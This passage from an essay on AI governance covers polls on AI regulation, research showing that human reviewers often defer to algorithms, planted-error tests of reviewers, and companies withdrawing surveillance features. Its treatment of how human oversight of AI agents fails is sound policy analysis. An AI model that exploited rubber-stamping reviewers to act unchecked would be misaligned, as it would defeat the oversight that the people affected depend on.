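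The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* reports a Pew survey in which 67% had little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively, and 59% had little or none in companies to develop it responsibly. Lundgren and Tallberg found no link between distrusting the government and wanting less regulation. But a politician who wants to block a particular bill can still exploit the distrust by attacking the agency that would enforce the bill.

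An Ipsos poll published in 2021 found that 61% of people across 28 countries opposed autonomous weapons. Governments had already been discussing these weapons for years, but a UN conference in Geneva did not agree to start developing rules until 21 November 2026. The Science Diplomat reported that the conference left open whether the rules would be legally binding, which the United States and Russia have resisted. Nine days later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed the Manchester Compact. His call for humans always to keep control of AI matches what most people tell pollsters, but it is too early to know whether it will lead to anything.

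Public opinion seems to have had the most effect on proposals that were simple, visible and also opposed by powerful officials. The question of how a machine should weigh one right against another meets none of these conditions. Most of the surveys are also about AI in general, so someone who wants a law against fake videos counts the same as someone who wants a human to decide on parole. A government could satisfy many of the 75% without regulating an agent like the one in Ana's building.

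### When the human in charge defers to the machine

The most popular safeguard, having a person approve each decision, is also one of the easiest to write into law. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight required. Reviewers tend to defer to the machine, and when they overrule it, they often make the result worse. Green thought such policies could even do harm, because they make it easier to justify using a faulty system and let its makers shift the blame to the person who approves the decision.

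Later research supports much of this, with some qualifications. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, and the losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. But the combination tended to do better when the humans alone were better than the AI. People may be better than AI at weighing privacy against property, though this is hard to prove without an agreed answer.

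In three Dutch experiments, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's advice than the same advice from a human expert. In one experiment, people were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about the person concerned, whether it came from an algorithm or a human, but the researchers didn't find this effect when they tested civil servants. They ran that last experiment shortly after a national scandal about a discriminatory algorithm, which may have made the civil servants more cautious.

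Even a poor reviewer can be useful if one kind of mistake is much worse than the other. Suppose the agent in Ana's building recommends 1,000 searches, 50 of them unjustified. The manager stops 10 of those 50, but also stops 20 of the 950 that were justified. This raises the number of wrong outcomes from 50 to 60, but ten fewer innocent people have their mail opened, while 20 thefts may go unsolved. Many residents would accept that trade, but a hospital should not accept a similar one if wrongly stopping a treatment kills the patient.

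The proposed fixes try to ensure that the reviewer actually reviews each case. In an experiment by Ujué Agudo and colleagues (2024), people judged defendants in simulated trials with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. The AI's mistakes harmed their judgements most when they saw its answer before giving their own, which supports having the manager write down a verdict first. The AI Act also requires designers to help overseers stay aware of their tendency to trust a machine too much. Such a warning is easy to add, but it doesn't give a manager with 200 cases a day any more time to review them.

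A landlord could measure the problem by planting some bad recommendations and counting how many the manager approves. Airports already test their staff this way, by adding images of guns to X-rays of ordinary bags. If the manager misses most of the planted errors, the approval step isn't protecting anyone and the agent should lose its access to the messages.

Green proposes that a government agency should have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the agency's case before it could use the system. Under a similar rule for a building, the landlord would have to publish the results of the planted-error test and let the residents vote. Such a rule would probably be popular nationally, since more than seven in ten American voters in a survey described by The Fulcrum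 wanted AI programs that make high-impact decisions to pass a test before anyone uses them.

It is risky for lawmakers to enact exactly what people ask for in surveys. People who want a human to make the final decision presumably want protection from the machine's mistakes, or someone who will answer for them. A law that only requires a person to sign off on the machine's decisions would match what they asked for but do little to provide either.

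### What companies build, limit and withhold

Public attitudes can affect products without any law. In August 2021 Apple announced that iPhones would check photos against a list of known child abuse images before uploading them to its cloud storage. After about 30 matches, an Apple employee would have reviewed them before the company reported the account to the authorities. Security researchers and privacy groups objected, mainly that Apple would be scanning innocent people's photos and that governments might demand searches for other things. Human review didn't address these concerns. Apple delayed the plan within a month and dropped it in 2022.

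Facebook also gave up a product in 2021, when it stopped recognising faces in users' photos and deleted the face data of more than a billion people. The company cited public concern, but it had also recently agreed to pay $650 million to settle a privacy lawsuit in Illinois, so it is hard to know how much public attitudes alone contributed. It later brought face recognition back for narrower purposes, such as catching fraudulent advertisements that use celebrities' faces. People seem more willing to accept face recognition when they can see who benefits from it.

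Companies often respond to a fairly small part of the public. According to *U.S. Public Opinion on the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Google dissolved an AI ethics board in 2019 after employees and outside groups protested about two of its members. Employees and campaigners can embarrass a company within days, while customers who vaguely dislike a feature mostly keep using it.

Some AI companies now consult a wider range of people in advance. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* (2026) lists Microsoft, PayPal and several other firms as partners in the Stanford forum. Tech Policy Press describes an earlier project in which Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had 1,000 people draft principles for an AI. Anthropic later added one of these principles, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. The participants had a real but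 modest influence, and Anthropic decided which principle to adopt. *Surveys Considered Harmful?* (2024) notes that surveys already influence company strategies and government policy, and questions how well they serve the people who answer them.

The resulting agents will probably ask for permission a lot, because people request this and it protects the company if something goes wrong. In Ana's building, the manager might get forty requests a day and stop reading them by the second week. An agent with no access to the messages would need to ask far less often, but it would be harder to sell to a landlord who wants every stolen bicycle found.
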